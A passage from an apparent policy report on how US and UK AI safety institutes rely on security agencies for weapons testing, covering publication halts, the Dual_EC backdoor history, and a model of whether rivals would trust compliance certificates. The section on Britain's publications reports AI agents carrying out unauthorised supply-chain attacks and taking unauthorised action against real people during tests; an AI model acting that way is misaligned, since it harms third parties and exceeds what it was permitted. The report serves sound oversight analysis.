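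Much of the expertise outside the agencies came from inside them or from people who work closely with them. OpenAI chose Gryphon Scientific for its experience with dangerous biological agents "in a national security setting". Amazon recruited some experts for their ten or more years in military, intelligence or police work. The advisory board for the Massachusetts trial included national security experts, and the researchers needed its approval to publish, though there is no sign that the board asked them to remove anything.

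A chemist who moves from Porton Down to UK AISI brings skill and judgement, but their knowledge of current threats soon goes out of date.

It is hard to tell how loyal former employees remain to their agency. They may still need it for a clearance or consulting work, and may not want to embarrass old friends. But someone who spent twenty years in a weapons laboratory knows where its staff tend to be overconfident, and may be its best critic. No public study seems to have compared the judgements of former agency scientists with those of other experts.

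An institute can still ask what incentives a person has. A chemist on loan from Dstl who has a job to return to there has an obvious reason not to annoy Dstl. A retired chemist with a secure pension and no wish to return has much less reason, even if both learned the same things from the same colleagues.

### Dependence by weapon type

The table gives a rough estimate of how much an institute depends on security agencies for each kind of test.

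| Subject of the test | What outsiders can judge | What mostly the agencies know | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a nuclear weapon | Textbook physics, through stand-in questions | Working dimensions and why designs fail | Very high |
| Nuclear smuggling and radiological weapons | Most of an attacker's plan | How guards protect particular sites | Moderate |
| Chemical weapons | Synthesis, industrial chemicals, whether models refuse | Practical experience of making and spreading the agents | Moderate |
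| Biological weapons | Growing and altering pathogens | Producing and spreading them as weapons, and who is trying | Fairly low |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Undisclosed flaws and the abilities of foreign services | Low for criminals, high for foreign services |

A fairly simple experiment could replace these estimates with measurements, though no government seems to have published one. Experts with and without security clearances would separately mark the same set of answers from a model, and the organisers would count how often the two groups disagreed.

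Experts disagree with one another, so at least two people from each group would have to mark every answer. The Amazon study's definition of a disagreement could be reused. In that study, two technical and two operational experts marked each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Another expert joined them if two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood.

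Suppose two university chemists disagree about 15% of the answers, and a university chemist and one with security clearance disagree about 17%. Clearance would add almost nothing, and the institute could rely on the university. If the university and cleared chemists disagreed about 40%, the institute would need the cleared chemists unless it could explain the gap some other way. The organisers should also count separately the answers that only cleared experts consider dangerous, since a civilian institute would miss these. Even if uncleared experts missed none of 100 dangerous answers, their true miss rate could still be about 3%.

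Retired weapons scientists could form a third group. If their marks matched those of serving scientists, the institutes could get most of the expertise by hiring them. If they consistently agreed with the agencies on answers where the secret information made no difference, that would be some evidence that they had also kept loyalties to the agencies or habits shared with them.

Governments could publish the counts for chemistry, biology and hacking without revealing any of the questions. The nuclear version would have to stay in a secure building under the rules on Restricted Data, and a physicist without a clearance who took part might never learn the result. The US centre could recommend such comparisons in the final version of its guide to uplift studies. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

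## Whether security agencies change what is tested and published

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration rewrote the US centre's mission, told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models and planned to put its senior staff under White House supervision. The known orders came from politicians and their appointees, not from the NSA or the weapons laboratories. Critics of ties with security agencies can cite these events, which show how little protection a civilian institute has, but an institute that cut every tie with the NSA would still answer to the commerce secretary and the president.

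### Choosing what to test

The AI Safety Institute's 2024 strategy covered risks to individual rights as well as to public safety and national security. The centre's mission is now narrower, and NIST directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security. The centre must also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign models. It is to "represent U.S. interests internationally" by opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and to help secure American dominance of international standards.

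The international duties look like trade policy. Weaker foreign rules would benefit American AI companies, but it is hard to see how they would benefit a signals intelligence service. When Lutnick announced the new mission in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Someone acting for the security agencies would be unlikely to say that. The mission statement mentions these agencies only as bodies the centre should coordinate with. They may well influence its choice of tests through that coordination, but the public cannot see what they ask for.

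UK AISI's published aims include no comparable duty to resist foreign regulation. Its work also still extends beyond its security partners' specialities, although ministers narrowed its remit in February 2025. Since then, it has published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI models persuade people, whether they flatter users, and whether they disclose that they are AI when asked.

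An institute would show more independence by testing something a security agency would prefer to avoid, such as how well AI models can monitor a population. Neither institute seems to have published such a test. Pressure from the agencies could explain this, but the institutes may also have simply followed ministers' requests for work on weapons and hacking.

### The order to stop public reports

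On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the pause would last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

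The officials' reported reason was a growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There was also a dispute over who should do the work. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

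On the available evidence, the order to stop publishing was a White House decision with a security justification. Cairncross is a presidential appointee who works in the White House, not an intelligence officer, and no public account includes a request from the NSA for the pause. The NSA did benefit, since its secret assessments would face less public competition, and it could have asked for the pause privately.

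### What the US centre published before and after

NIST's list of the centre's publications and the dates on individual reports differ from what most people would expect after reading about the order.

| Date | Publication | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with UK AISI | United States |
| December 2024 | Test of OpenAI's o1, with UK AISI | United States |
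| September 2025 | Evaluation of several DeepSeek models | China |
| After 6 November 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| *9 June 2026* | *The Wall Street Journal reports the order* | |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | China |
| 23 July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | China |
| After 14 August 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | China |
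| Autumn 2026 | Guidance on responding to AI incidents | |
| November 2026 | Draft guidance on weapons uplift tests | |

The centre continued to publish assessments of Chinese models after the order, the first less than six weeks later. It had not published an assessment of an American model for almost eighteen months before the order, so the order did not cause those assessments to stop. The order may have blocked reports in preparation, perhaps on models from the companies that had signed testing agreements in May. NIST's list omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, so it could also omit a report on an American model, but that seems unlikely given how many people in Washington were looking for one.

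The centre was still testing American models in the summer. In its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3, CAISI (2026) said the testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models used for comparison. The best of these completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, but the report's text does not name the American models. UK AISI had already published hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name that spring, so the British government had made more information public about particular American models than the US government had.

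The centre appears to have published no assessment of an American model in 2025 or 2026, though its reports on Chinese models continued at least into the second half of August. Since then its list contains only guidance. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, opens by saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Read literally, that is wrong, because the centre had published three model assessments since the order. The story is more accurate later, where it says that Congress asked in August why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing.

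The pattern does not fit the official reason well. If officials feared that public reports would help people misuse AI, they should have worried most about reports on open-weight models, because anyone can remove those models' safeguards. Yet CAISI (2026) published findings that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. An attacker could use that report to choose a model. A report on a closed American model would be less useful, because the developer can suspend accounts and tighten the safeguards.

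The White House announced on 3 August that the framework required by the executive order was complete. A pause meant to last only while the government put the order into effect should have ended around then, or officials should at least have explained why it had to continue.

Competition with China explains the pattern better, since a report that a Chinese model is weaker or less secure helps American companies sell theirs. Another explanation is that the centre can download Chinese open-weight models without needing permission, whereas American developers lend it unreleased models under agreements that may limit what it publishes. Both probably contributed, and neither requires pressure from the NSA.

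### Directors and supervisors

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the job within days in April 2026, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, was also running the centre.

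Meanwhile the White House was becoming more involved in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in about April Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre when he told it to stop publishing. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

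The November story is less definite. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows that the three officials have moved.

Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions and that its findings will be altered or muted to please the technology industry, but they do not mention intelligence agencies. Their worry about industry has some basis, since CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump set up the group after meeting the leaders of the country's largest AI companies.

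Others argue that closeness to the president will give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because NIST cannot order security agencies to lend it experts, but a White House official close to the president might get one released with a phone call. So far, though, the public can see little benefit. The centre's budget had not grown by November, and it was publishing less about new models than before.

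In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI czar, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country ahead in AI. Clayton is both a political appointee and the head of the intelligence community, so if he intervened in the centre's tests, it would be hard to say whether he was acting for the president or for the agencies. Nothing public suggests that he has intervened, and the reports name Kratsios and Cairncross, not Clayton, as the centre's supervisors.

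### The Anthropic ban and the nuclear tests

In February 2026 a dispute between the defence department and Anthropic over limits on military uses of Claude put the government's best-known nuclear tests of an AI model in doubt. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* reports that Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, though agencies would get six months to find replacements.

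NNSA's red-teaming tested Claude rather than relying on it, but the president did not distinguish between the two. When asked about the consequences a week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). As of early December 2026, neither NNSA nor Anthropic seems to have announced the outcome, and the public does not know whether the tests stopped, continued or resumed.

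Other agencies had mixed experiences. The US centre had renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic by May, so the ban did not end all government testing of the company's models. But DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that parts of the NSA had lost access to a model the agency valued because of the dispute, and NNSA could easily have lost access too.

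If the tests did stop, Anthropic could still run the classifier it built with NNSA's help, because it operates on the company's own systems, but the testing of new models would suffer. Public accounts of NNSA's work name only two models, both from 2024 and far weaker than anything Anthropic has released this year. The company announced Mythos in April, about six weeks after the ban. A halt in March would have prevented the weapons scientists from testing the newer models, which they had most reason to examine.

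This episode comes closer than anything else in the American record to what critics fear. The defence department wanted an AI company's product on its own terms, and it started a dispute that threatened an unrelated safety programme. But nobody appears to have been trying to influence a test result, and the contract dispute became a government-wide ban only when the president intervened. The episode also weakens the case for having the security agencies do the testing themselves, because NNSA is a weapons agency with its own laboratories and clearances, and these did not protect its work from politics.

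### Britain's publications

UK AISI works with Dstl and GCHQ but has continued to publish unwelcome findings about named models. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has published joint work with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and still released detailed results on models' hacking abilities.

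The institute also disclosed a serious failure in one of its own routine hacking tests, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published an incident report, then in October a longer investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. The people affected might have made the incident public anyway, so the disclosure doesn't prove unusual candour, but the institute probably wouldn't have published the second account if it routinely hid embarrassing results.

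In 2026 the AI Security Institute published at least eight posts on AI and hacking, but only two specifically on biology and none specifically on chemical weapons. This difference could arise because Dstl discouraged publication, or because the institute's own biologists and chemists independently concluded that detailed results would help an attacker.

British ministers have also had less reason than American ones to suppress bad news about AI models, because most of the leading models come from American companies. UK AISI does have freedom to publish, but it might find it harder to publish a critical report on a product that a British government was trying to sell abroad, or on a system that the defence ministry had just bought.

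### Has anyone changed a finding?

No public case establishes that an official altered an institute's finding about weapons. There is a little evidence that institutes report honestly on hacking. The US centre judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as an American model about four months older, and the AI Security Institute separately estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If one institute had heavily distorted its result, the two would probably have disagreed. But they are close partners, and outsiders can repeat tests of hacking more easily than tests on other subjects.

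An altered finding about chemical weapons would be much harder to spot. Suppose a tester writes that a model gave "useful" help with one step in making a nerve agent, and a defence scientist who reviews the draft has the word changed to "limited". The scientist may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the change was a good correction or an improper one, because the institute publishes only the final version, or nothing, and the law forbids everyone involved from discussing the reasons.

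The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist. If someone initially thinks it 50% likely that a security agency has improperly changed at least one weapons finding, and such a change would have only a 20% chance of becoming public by now, hearing of no cases should lower their estimate only to about 44%. The June order reached the newspapers within a week of the executive order, which shows that unhappy officials do talk to reporters. But an official who leaks a classified finding risks prison, not just the job they would risk by leaking an unclassified instruction.

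Auditors with security clearances could do much better by comparing the testers' original marks with the final reports and reading every comment that a security agency had made on the drafts. If officials had changed one finding in ten, an auditor who checked 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of detecting at least one change, provided the institute had kept the original marks. An independent expert would still need to judge whether each change was justified.

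A list of the tests that staff proposed and managers rejected, with the name of whoever objected, would help show whether security agencies change what is tested. It would also help to know how many finished reports the institute had withheld from publication and who had asked for each delay. Governments could release most of this information without describing any weapon. The Energy Department could clear up the uncertainty about NNSA by stating publicly whether its scientists are still testing Claude.

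## What happened when NIST relied on the NSA for cryptography

No security agency has been publicly proven to have changed an AI institute's findings. But the NSA did get a suspect design into a standard issued by NIST, the agency that now houses the US centre. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers, which computers use to make encryption keys. The NSA had supplied two of them, and one of these, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), very probably contained a back door that let the NSA predict the numbers and read messages encrypted with keys made from them.

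### Why NIST asked the NSA

NIST writes encryption standards for the civilian parts of the US government, and companies and foreign governments often adopt them too. When it asked for proposals for a national encryption standard in 1973, it employed no cryptographers, according to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022). The NSA had many, so it assessed the proposals.

In 1987 Congress gave NIST responsibility for the standards but required it to use the NSA's technical advice. In 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement that gave the NSA more control than Congress seems to have intended. It set up a working group with three members from each agency. Either side could take a dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce, but the commerce secretary was unlikely to win an argument about national security.

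Kostyuk and Landau found that the NSA's members overrode NIST's in several disputes. One was over Clipper, an encryption scheme in which the government would hold copies of users' keys. Only two of the 320 public comments NIST received supported the scheme, but NIST approved it in 1994. Few outsiders knew that NIST's staff had objected.

By the 2000s NIST had cryptographers, but they did not specialise in elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics that Dual_EC used. John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, tried to explain the generator's security in an early draft. He added a note saying "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asking for help from someone who understood the subject. He had already suggested "one of the NSA guys" for a neighbouring passage. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces both notes.

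### How the back door worked

Computers need many unpredictable numbers, and collecting them from physical noise is slow. A random number generator therefore stretches one short random number into a long stream. It keeps a secret number, called the state, and in each round uses it to calculate an output to release and a new state to replace the old one. When two computers set up a secure connection, they send some outputs unencrypted over the internet and use later ones as secret keys. This is safe only if nobody can work out the state from an output.

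Dual_EC used two published constants, P and Q, both points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. In each round, the generator multiplied Q by its current state to get the output, and P by that state to get the next state.

The problem is easier to see with ordinary numbers in place of elliptic curve points. Suppose Q is 5, P is 15 and the state is 7. The output is 7 × 5 = 35, and the next state is 7 × 15 = 105. With real points, an eavesdropper who saw the output could not divide it by Q to find the state. But someone who knew that P was three times Q could multiply the output by 3 to get 105, the next state. They could then run the generator themselves and predict everything it would produce.

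In the real generator, the secret multiplier is a 78-digit number, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014). Whoever chose the constants could have picked the multiplier first and used it to calculate one point from the other, and nobody else could have recovered the multiplier from P and Q. The generator discarded 16 of the 256 bits in each output, which left an attacker only 65,536 possibilities to try.

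To test the attack, Bernstein and colleagues helped replace the constants in several security products with new ones whose multiplier they knew. They could then recover the state from the opening exchange of a secure connection. On a small computing cluster, this took at most 2.4 seconds for one product and about three hours for another.

### Seven years in the standard

NIST had a warning about the generator before it published anything. In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for a random private key. Choosing Q another way would have made it much harder for anyone to know the multiplier, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had rejected this idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

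By 2005, members of an industry committee working on the same design, including NIST, knew that whoever chose the points could have a back door. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them. NIST added instructions for choosing other points but advised users against it, and its rules for certifying products required the NSA's points. NIST published the standard in June 2006.

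The public warning came in August 2007, when the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk at a cryptography conference. *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, their slides, explained the attack and pointed out that the standard gave no derivation for Q. NIST told a critic that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and kept the generator. Between July 2008 and March 2014, it issued 73 validation certificates for products that included Dual_EC, according to a count by the cr.yp.to blog.

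In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. One memo described getting the standard adopted as "a challenge in finesse". Within days NIST reopened the standard for comment, and that month it advised people to stop using the Dual_EC generator. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. In April 2014 NIST removed Dual_EC from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence in the generator.

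Nobody has published the secret multiplier, so the proof is incomplete. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for everyone else to choose different constants. His account is hard to reconcile with NIST's certification rules. It is even harder to reconcile with the payment to RSA, because an agency that wanted a slow, inelegant generator only for itself had no obvious reason to pay a company to give it to other people.

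### What the outside advisers concluded

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee recruited seven experts from universities, industry and a standards body, and published its conclusions and their individual reports in July 2014 as *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote the fullest account. He thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door, and found that NIST had believed in good faith that there wasn't one. NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on staff at the time, and its cryptographers were busy with other parts of the standard, so they deferred to the NSA.

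In 2006, researchers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased, which should have disqualified it. NIST could have fixed the bias by discarding more bits of each output. This would also have closed the back door, because every extra bit discarded doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked themselves whether there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. Felten pointed out that NIST could easily have chosen new constants at random in a public ceremony, which would have removed the doubt regardless of what anyone thought of the NSA.

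One of the experts, Steven Lipner of Microsoft, saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately weakened the generator. Another, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, thought the NSA had cleverly manipulated the process, but could not tell whether it had also put pressure on NIST's staff or whether NIST had been complicit. He had not seen the internal documents, and the NSA was still reviewing the two agencies' correspondence before its release. Nobody from the NSA attended the experts' main meeting.

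The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, keep better records, and develop standards through open competitions where it could. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able "to assess it and reject it when warranted", with its own staff or with help from outside cryptographers. The committee also told NIST's managers to ask for changes to its required consultation with the NSA wherever that got in the way of the best standards.

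### What NIST changed

Some of the changes had begun earlier. A new agreement in 2010 dropped the provision that let either agency refer a dispute to the two secretaries, which halted NIST's work until they settled it. By June 2014 NIST had an elliptic curve specialist on its staff and had begun requiring its standards to acknowledge everything the NSA had contributed or written. The 2006 standard had credited the NSA with "contributions" but had not named it as the main author, according to Benton's *Government Announces Steps to Restore Confidence on Encryption Standards*. In March 2016 NIST finished new written procedures that incorporated the committee's recommendations.

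These reforms seem to have worked, at least for NIST. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that it largely regained cryptographers' trust and that no credible rival has replaced it. They partly credit the reputation it had built with an earlier competition. In 1997 NIST invited proposals for a new encryption standard from anywhere in the world and let researchers publish attacks on one another's designs. Only one of the fifteen full submissions came solely from Americans, and two Belgians won. People who had seen NIST run an honest process could believe that the NSA had fooled it. NIST also benefited from the lack of an alternative, so continued use of its standards is weaker evidence of trust than it looks.

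### Allies reject Simon and Speck

The NSA recovered less well. In 2013 it published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, designed for devices with little computing power, and in 2014 the American delegation proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Norway and Germany objected early on. Only four countries replied to the first consultation, and of those only Russia and the United States supported the ciphers.

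*Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) describes the dispute that followed. Delegates from Germany, Japan and Israel opposed the ciphers, and experts from those countries worried that the NSA was promoting them because it knew how to break them. "I don't trust the designers," said Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, who cited the Snowden documents. A German delegate asked how companies could be expected to rely on algorithms from a source that had compromised an ISO standard a few years earlier. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but even he said that trust in the US government's participants was now "non-existent".

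The delegates also had technical complaints. The NSA did not at first explain its design choices, and when it published an explanation in 2017, critics found that it added little about security to what outside researchers had already worked out. The agency assured ISO that it knew of no way to exploit the ciphers, but its representatives would not tell delegates whether they knew of any unpublished attacks. Both positions could be honest, since an attack can work on a weakened version of a cipher and fail against the full one, but they were unlikely to reassure anyone who remembered Dual_EC.

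The NSA dropped the smaller versions of the ciphers, which persuaded some delegates but not enough. In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group stressed that the vote was not a judgement on the ciphers' security. The ciphers had failed to win enough confidence, and their designers had refused to provide more information.

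In November 2018, however, ISO published narrower standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips companies attach to goods to track them, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

### How well the comparison fits AI testing

The NSA's advice has also improved standards. IBM's design won the 1970s competition and became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA suggested changes to the tables that scramble the data but did not explain them, so people suspected a trick. Years later, academic researchers discovered a powerful method of attack and realised that the changes had protected DES against it.

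But the NSA also pressed for a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key IBM wanted, which left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try. In 1998 a $250,000 machine found a DES key in 56 hours. At the same speed, a 64-bit key would have taken around 20 months.

The NSA strengthened the standard in one way and weakened it in another, and NIST had no cryptographer who could tell which change was which. An AI safety institute that takes advice on nerve agents without employing a chemist is in much the same position. It can't check the advice, but refusing it would also be a mistake because it might be right.

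The comparison is weaker on motive. The NSA reads other people's messages, so it gains from weak encryption, whereas a Porton Down chemist has no obvious reason to want a chatbot that helps terrorists. The closest match is hacking, where the NSA both uses AI models and evaluates them.

Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published standard to find the problem with Dual_EC, and it still took a leak six years later to get NIST to act. Nobody outside government can examine a classified test of an AI model's weapons knowledge in this way, so a flaw in one could last much longer.

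NIST's best remedy, the open competition, does not carry over well to weapons testing either. Kostyuk and Landau describe a worry from the 1997 competition that if the NSA told NIST about a secret weakness in an entry, NIST would struggle to reject the entry without explaining why. The problem never arose in that competition, but it would arise constantly in weapons testing, whenever a cleared expert called an answer dangerous for reasons the institute could not publish.

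An AI safety institute that asks NIST's "wrong question", whether it trusts its borrowed experts, will usually answer yes, as NIST did. It would do better to ask whether those experts could change a result without anyone noticing and, if they could, to fix that weakness even if the experts are entirely honest.

The ISO dispute is probably the most discouraging part of this history for an institute that wants foreign governments to believe its findings. The delegates, many of them from friendly countries, had the full designs of Simon and Speck and several years of published attempts to break them. A government asked to accept the result of a secret weapons test would have far less evidence to judge it by.

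## Whether a rival state would believe the result

Under a ban on AI help with weapons, a government would have two reasons to doubt a certificate of compliance from a rival state's institute. The institute's staff might have tested honestly but missed a violation, or their government might have interfered with the test. Borrowing weapons experts from defence and intelligence agencies makes an honest mistake less likely, but it may also make the government receiving the certificate more likely to suspect interference.

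### A simple model

Let f be the chance that an honest test misses a violation, and c the chance the rival assigns to steering. If the state is breaking the ban, steering always produces a clean certificate, and an honest test produces one with probability f. A violator therefore gets a clean certificate with probability c + (1 − c)f.

In an invented example, a civilian institute without weapons experts misses half of all violations, and the rival believes there is a 5% chance that the result was steered. The rival would then put a violator's chance of getting a clean certificate at 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. With borrowed experts, the institute misses only a tenth of violations, but the rival may be more suspicious of steering. If suspicion rises to 30%, the violator's chance falls to 0.37, and a clean certificate is better evidence of compliance than it was without the experts. If suspicion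 rises to 60%, the chance is 0.64 and the certificate is worse evidence. The break-even suspicion is about 47%.

Suppose also that the rival initially thought it 70% likely that the state was complying, and that a complying state would get a clean result only 95% of the time, because testers sometimes raise false alarms. The rival can then use Bayes' rule to update its estimate after seeing the certificate.

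| Institute | f | c | Violator's chance of a clean certificate | Rival's belief that the state complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons experts | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 81% |
| Experts, some suspicion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 86% |
| Experts, strong suspicion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 78% |

The chance of catching a violator is (1 − c)(1 − f). The experts raise the second factor from 0.5 to 0.9, so they improve the certificate unless the first factor, the rival's confidence that nobody steered the test, falls by more than about 44%. The break-even value of c therefore depends on how much the rival trusted the institute to begin with. It is about 47% if the rival already saw a 5% chance that the government would steer a civilian institute, as in the example, and about 78% if it saw a 60% chance. The 5% is probably too low, because few governments would trust a rival's commerce department that much.

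Repeating the test has limited value because a government that steers one test would presumably steer the other. Two honest tests by the expert institute would both miss a violation with probability 0.01 if their errors were independent. With c at 0.3, however, the violator's chance of two clean certificates is still about 0.31.

The model leaves out several factors. A government can't deliberately hide a violation it doesn't know about, so steering is less likely when a company breaks the ban on its own. The rival also has spies and can test any AI model on public sale, so the certificate matters most for unreleased and military systems. The rival may also believe a certificate privately but reject it publicly.

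### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent hospitalised the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in the English city of Salisbury. Scientists at nearby Porton Down, part of Dstl, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Britain says Soviet chemists developed. The British government blamed Russia. The main technical evidence came from Britain's own defence laboratory, which gave Russia a strong reason to question it.

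Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, to check the finding. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes how its team took blood from all three patients, after checking their identity documents, and collected its own samples from contaminated sites. The team kept a chain of custody, a record of who held each sample at every stage. It also asked for portions of the samples British officials had already taken, to check Porton Down's analysis.

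Two outside laboratories analysed the samples from the sites, and two others analysed the blood. Britain's representative said that all four detected the nerve agent (Wilson, 2018, *OPCW Executive Council meeting*).

These four were designated laboratories, which the OPCW authorises to analyse samples on its behalf. A laboratory needs outside accreditation and either three As or two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories, four of them temporarily suspended, in 24 countries. About two-thirds of the laboratories have a military or defence body in their names. The list includes Porton Down, Lawrence Livermore, two Chinese military laboratories and a Russian military laboratory. Another listed laboratory belongs to the Russian institute whose branch at Shikhany,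 according to Britain, was mainly responsible for developing Novichoks.

States can accept such a list partly because no single laboratory decides the result. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes the usual procedure, in which inspectors split each sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five in case they need outside analysis, which at least two laboratories must carry out. If the state disputes the result, it can test its own portion.

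The OPCW also uses control samples, whose contents it already knows. If a laboratory misses a chemical in a control sample, or reports one that isn't there, the OPCW knows the laboratory made a mistake.

Russia still disputed the result. On 14 April its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, named the Swiss laboratory at Spiez as one of the four and claimed that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating drug that he said had been in NATO arsenals. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) notes that Lavrov also confirmed the presence of A-234, which is a Novichok. Four days later the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained that the chemical was an ingredient of BZ that the OPCW had put in the control sample. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), he added that two laboratories had reported finding it. Lavrov had therefore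 presented a successful check on the laboratories as evidence against the test.

Secrecy made Lavrov's claim harder to rebut. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories analyse which samples, and Spiez's contract prevented it from confirming or denying the claim.

Russia's ambassador to the OPCW had a better argument. Shulgin (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, complained that specialists could not reach a final conclusion without the chemical and spectral data, which he said the OPCW had given only to London. Every member state could read a classified report with the agent's name and structure, but Üzümcü confirmed that the OPCW does not share the laboratories' full reports with member states, to protect the laboratories' identities. It was reasonable to want the raw data, but Shulgin also demanded access to the victims and to everything Britain knew about the incident.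 Before the results came out, Russia's embassy in London had tweeted that Russia would accept them only if its own experts took part.

Shulgin's remarks about Porton Down are probably the most relevant to AI institutes. He reasoned that its chemists could have recognised a Novichok only by comparing it with a sample, so the laboratory must have a stock. He used the chemists' competence as evidence against them. In the model's terms, he argued from a low f to a high c.

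Salisbury is a hard case because Russia was the accused, and a guilty state would deny any finding, however good the procedure. Russia has continued to deny responsibility. Coast FM's *Russia denies being behind Salisbury poisonings* (2025) reports that the Russian ambassador rejected the findings of the official inquiry into Dawn Sturgess's death after the attack.

The OPCW's work may have mattered more to undecided states. Many of Britain's allies expelled Russian diplomats in March, before the OPCW had any results, but the Swiss foreign ministry said on 27 March that it would wait for the investigations before drawing conclusions. A certificate from an AI institute might similarly do more to persuade Switzerland or India than to persuade the rival it was written for.

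An AI institute would also have a harder task than the OPCW did. The portions of a chemical sample are alike, and a laboratory can identify a nerve agent without learning how to make it. Even if institutes adapted the split-sample method to AI models, a rival's experts would have to read a dangerous answer to recheck it, and could learn from it how to make a weapon.

### How American spying damaged the inspections in Iraq

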